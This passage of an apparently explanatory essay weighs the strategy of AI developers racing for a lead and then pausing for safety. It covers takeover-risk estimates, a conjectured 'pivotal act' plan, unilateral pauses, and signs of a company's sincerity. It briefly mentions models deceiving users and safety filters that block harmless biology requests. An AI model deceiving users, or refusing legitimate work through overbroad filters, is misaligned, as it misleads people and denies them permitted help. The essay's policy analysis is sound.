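| 50% | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 75% | 16 | 8 | 4 |

If a month of pausing does as much for safety as six ordinary months, racing against a fairly careful rival improves safety only when the developer is at least two-thirds likely to use its lead to pause. If the rival would ignore a year's worth of safety work that the developer would use, racing improves safety even if the developer never pauses.

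That proviso may be unrealistic, because a company that never pauses may also ignore safety work. If a company either does both or does neither, the threshold in the middle of the table rises from 4 to 6.

The calculation also favours racing by assuming that research would go at its normal speed in all 12 lost months. If AI development were slower, developers would spend longer at every stage, including the late stage when AI does much of the safety research. If research goes six times as fast at that stage, and more than about 1.2 of the lost months would have come then, racing would lose more work than the 18 months' worth that the pause produces. A developer that races in order to have a productive pause may therefore be giving up equally productive time.

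Nobody has measured *A* or *B*. The calculation also includes only two benefits of racing, the pause and the use of existing safety work, and leaves out others, such as influence over laws.

### Objections and replies

**Racing speeds up rivals.** When a company sets a new capability record, it shows followers what is possible and gives their investors a reason to pay for more chips. In Gan's model, rivals cut their capability research by 30% when one company nearly stops its own. A counterargument is that Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developers have many reasons of their own to hurry. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) cites one reaction to Amodei's November essay that contrasts his call for government to stop recursive self-improvement with Google's apparent progress towards it.

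The reply is somewhat persuasive, but it fits badly with the claim that a leading company can improve safety across the industry. A company with enough influence to change its rivals' safety practices probably affects their speed too.

**Every contender thinks it is the most careful.** If three companies each believe this, at least two are wrong. Worry about the leader has also led people to start rival companies. OpenAI's founders did not want Google to control advanced AI, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a more safety-conscious company.

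In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to racing ahead on moral grounds. He compares the thoughtful version of the plan with a nationalistic one and finds that both amount to saying that AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it first. He prefers methods, such as open argument, that work better for people who are right than for people who merely believe they are. Winning a race doesn't meet that standard, because computing power helps both careful and careless developers.

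Defenders can answer that some developers are more careful than others and that outsiders can check this, for instance by comparing how often companies' models deceive users or how long companies test before release. But these comparisons cover present conduct with present models, so they are weaker evidence of what a company would do with a large lead and a far more powerful system.

A developer may be right to save its lead for later, because a month's pause produces more safety research once AI can do more of the work. But this argument will also seem to hold next month, so the developer can keep postponing the pause, each time for a good reason, until a rival catches up.

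A rough test for whether to delay a pause is to compare how fast the pause would gain value with the risk of losing the lead in the meantime. If AI's help takes safety research from 2 to 6 times normal speed over a year, the value of a month-long pause grows by about 10% each month. Delaying then makes sense only if the chance of losing the whole lead is below about 9% a month. A well-protected national lead might meet that test, but a lead like OpenAI's in September 2026, which lasted only weeks, would not.

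Gaining a lead and using it for safety require different habits. A company gets ahead by raising money, hiring people who want to build more capable systems, and releasing products quickly. To pause, it has to disappoint the investors, staff and customers it gained that way. In his notes on *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, Andy Matuschak complains that Anthropic's statement of its strategy never discusses these incentives. He expects them to push founders, funders and employees strongly towards going faster.

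Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, describes the resignation of David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its major models. Robinson argued that the problem is the companies' culture, which lies deeper than particular rules or laws. Mowshowitz agrees that culture matters, because people determined to get around rules will find a way. He credits Anthropic with working hard on its culture, but he has met staff who seem to think they will muddle through because they are better at running things than their competitors.

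Anthropic points to its record in reply. It kept its Mythos-class models from general release for four months, though its researchers could still use them. This is evidence that it will give up sales, but a pause in research would be harder for its staff.

**Even a careful leader may not know how to use the extra time.** In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the risks of powerful AI. Greenblatt objected that it strongly implied Anthropic could handle the danger if it were in the lead and had a small buffer to spend on safety. "I do not think Anthropic has this covered," he wrote, and he thought many of its safety staff would agree. He accepted that a buffer would help, but expected the risk to remain very high even with Anthropic in the lead.

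Some of this disagreement is about how likely it is that aligning superintelligence needs a pause of ten years or more. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* puts the chance at 15%. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, agreed that this was the key question but put the chance at about 5%. The essay's author admits that at 5% he would be unsure how to weigh this danger against catastrophic misuse. He also suspects that Anthropic's employees have biased reasons for choosing a low figure.

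If alignment does need ten years, a three-month lead achieves almost nothing, and the race takes away a year of research time. Defenders of racing can reply that the leader only has to produce AI trustworthy enough to continue the alignment work. A short pause would then be more useful, but the plan would depend heavily on the leader's ability to recognise such an AI.

### A race with less than a month to spend

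*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), one of the longest critiques of Anthropic's approach, appeared on the forum LessWrong on 29 November 2026, the day before the company announced its six-week delay. CA23 infers from the company's behaviour that it is racing to build the most capable AI it believes it can control, and will then use up its lead on alignment research. After that, CA23 thinks, Anthropic would let AI finish improving itself and gamble on a "pivotal act", a decisive step that stops anyone else from building dangerous AI.

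This is CA23's interpretation, not a published plan. The last part of it is hard to reconcile with Amodei's own account, in which Anthropic wants governments to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

CA23 calls the strategy deeply flawed but begins with six points in its favour:

- Making the world lastingly safe from AI is very hard, and few other plans for doing so are fully laid out.
- If the risk of misalignment is negligible, the strategy might be the best available.
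- People today are not especially moral, which might justify Anthropic in gaining power.
- Anthropic's models are obviously less misaligned in everyday ways than OpenAI's.
- Commercial success gives a company a great deal of influence over policy.
- Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

Better-behaved models, influence over policy and a good effect on competitors are real benefits, but a company could have all three while level with its rivals or slightly behind. These benefits are a better argument for having a strong, careful company near the front than for racing to be first. The point about human morality is the most uncomfortable, because the leaders of any company could use it to excuse taking power from everyone else.

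CA23's first objection is that Anthropic will probably have less than a month of lead to use for safety work. The near-tie between the top three American companies in late 2026 makes this plausible. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that even the American companies' lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months.

Anthropic might still gain a lead by automating AI research first, but it would have to go through that dangerous stage before it had any lead to spend on safety.

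The careful companies could also pause together and spend their common lead over China, an option Buterin includes in his summary of the plan. But spending a lead was attractive partly because a developer could do it without anyone else's agreement. If the leading companies are nearly level, they will still have to negotiate after racing, and their systems will be more dangerous by then.

### Whether to stop alone

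If racing is a bad bet, a careful company might stop instead. The blogger Scott Alexander opposes this in his 2026 essay *Against SURA*. SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". According to his definition, quoted by Mowshowitz, supporters say that a safety-minded company must stop even if others will carry on, that safety-minded staff should quit, and that a safety-minded country should ban or heavily restrict AI development whatever its rivals do.

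Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A. He expects it to fail, so he wants to preserve Plan C, his name for everything short of a global pause. In the best version of Plan C, safety-minded companies stay ahead, pause when their AI is close to becoming dangerous, and make it as safe as they can in the time available. If these companies stop now, he argues, the companies that care least about safety will lead, and Plan C will be much weaker when it is needed.

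Mowshowitz agrees that Plan A will probably fail and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks people who leave AI companies and raise the alarm obviously help the cause of a pause. He doubts that modest versions of stopping unilaterally harm Plan C overall. He also regards the argument that somebody else would do the work anyway as an excuse for taking part in something that might kill everyone.

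Lifland, assessing the plans in *AI 2040*, puts the takeover risk at 28% with a verified international slowdown, 60% if a leading company spends part of its lead on safety, and 75% in a plain race. Suppose the chance of an international slowdown is 10% (an invented figure), and that without one the leading company would spend part of its lead. The overall risk is then about 57%. If that company instead stopped for good, and the others raced unless there was a slowdown, stopping would have to raise the chance of a slowdown to about 39% to keep the risk the same.

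The calculation looks better for smaller steps, such as a group of resignations. If the resignations raise the chance of an agreement from 10% to 15%, they lower the overall risk as long as they add less than about 2 percentage points to the risk if no agreement follows.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) accuses Alexander of attacking the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In the version Irving defends, a company announces that it has stopped capability research, defines the pause in whatever way suits its own teams, and moves staff to alignment and products. If others do not follow, it resumes the research, so it risks only the ground it loses while waiting.

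Irving doesn't think it would be easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do, because such a promise requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' behaviour, which companies rarely do. A company that pauses first doesn't need a promise from anyone else, but it faces much the same problem when it has to decide whether its rivals have followed.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, also objected to Alexander's confidence in Plan C. Alexander had told him that a really good version would have a 90% or better chance of working, and Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Alexander said he started from a 25% chance of catastrophe overall and roughly halved it, because a really good Plan C would be a much better situation than he expects. *AI 2040* puts the takeover risk under its own Plan C at between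 20% and 70%, so his figure is optimistic even among people who take such plans seriously.

Both sides then argued by analogy. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander says that he supports the less bad party in American politics, and that he would not ask Ukraine to surrender on the grounds that war is evil. In one of Pace's analogies, a second militia plans to overthrow the Mexican government before the drug cartels can, and promises to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government should reward that militia or arrest it.

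Each set of analogies assumes part of the answer. Ukraine's victory would not endanger Ukrainians, but a careful developer's victory could kill everyone, including the developer. Pace's militia threatens what it says it will protect, but people who trust Anthropic would deny that its AI is nearly as dangerous. Which comparison fits best depends on how much safer the careful developer's AI would be, and that can't be learned from analogies.

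### Safety from second place

Critics have treated a remark attributed to Anthropic, "you can't do safety from second place", as a short statement of the argument for racing. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin included it in a list of complaints he published in October 2026, which Mowshowitz reproduces. Calvin says that Anthropic made the comment after the White House accord on superintelligence of 29 September, but he doesn't name the speaker.

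Amodei replied to the list and, according to Mowshowitz, agreed that Anthropic could have handled this and two other items better, so he does not seem to dispute that the comment came from the company. He defended a milder claim, that the race to the top is "hugely more effective" when the company pursuing it is at the frontier. In a footnote to his November essay, he adds that it still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead.

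Anthropic's history supports the footnote better than the slogan. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when no rival clearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4. As Mowshowitz acknowledges, the policy helped get OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and some American states later wrote the idea into law. By the time Anthropic first led Epoch's index, in June 2026, it had already weakened the policy, and Mowshowitz asks why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep.

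A company in second place has no lead to spend on safety, and it sees new faults later than the leader does. If it is only weeks behind, it can still study much the same faults a few weeks later. Falling a year behind would be more serious, because its research might no longer apply to the most capable systems. The remark would be easier to defend if it were about last place rather than second.

### Telling a strategy from an excuse

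Statements of concern are weak evidence that a company cares about safety, because a company that only wanted to win would also make them. rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, notes that the heads of the leading companies signed a public statement on extinction risk in 2023 and then sped up development. His advice to ignore whatever AI companies say about risk goes too far, since they also publish evidence of their own models' misbehaviour, but he is right to give more weight to what they do.

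Observers learn most about a company's sincerity from actions that a sincere company would take and an insincere one would not. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. If 90% of sincere companies and 60% of insincere ones would delay one training run by six weeks, seeing the delay raises the observer's confidence that the company is sincere only from 50% to 60%. If 50% of sincere companies and 5% of insincere ones would stop all capability research until their lead was nearly gone, seeing a company do so would raise that confidence from 50% to 91%. These figures are invented, but they show why a short delay is weak evidence of sincerity.

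By this standard, the costly choices that Amodei listed for Calvin vary in value. Anthropic's filters against bioweapons also block harmless requests from biologists, and competitors advertise their looser rules, so Anthropic loses customers without gaining an obvious advantage. It also loses business by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies and supporting chip controls, but those choices hold back its rivals. Neither kind of sacrifice shows that Anthropic would stop its own research.

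A company that races in order to pause should care about its lead over careless rivals and want everybody to slow down, so it should support laws that slow the whole industry, itself included. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days is consistent with supporting such laws. A draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress is evidence against that support, because Calvin says the bill would have overridden parts of state law while making it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. In November Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas.

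Such laws could also benefit the companies that ask for them. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, argues that rules aimed only at developers with large legal teams would let those developers write the rules and shut out newcomers. A sincere company could answer him by accepting rules that burden the leading developers most.

The company should also be willing to lose to a rival that is just as careful. If it is racing for the sake of safety, it has little reason to race such a rival, and the two could agree to pause together. A company that finds fault with every possible partner probably wants to win for other reasons.

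A company that plans to spend a lead on safety should give every audience the same message. Amodei once said on a podcast, as quoted by rahulxyz, that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building much bigger models than other organisations. In its 2023 fundraising material, Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Views can change, and a company needs a lead before it can spend one. But investors who paid for a permanent advantage may not expect the company to give it up.

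Finally, the company should say in advance what would make it stop, and let outsiders check whether those conditions have been met. Anthropic still sets the terms of its own pauses, a complaint made on techtrenches.dev. Amodei says the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. If he named the test results that would convince him, outsiders could hold him to that commitment.
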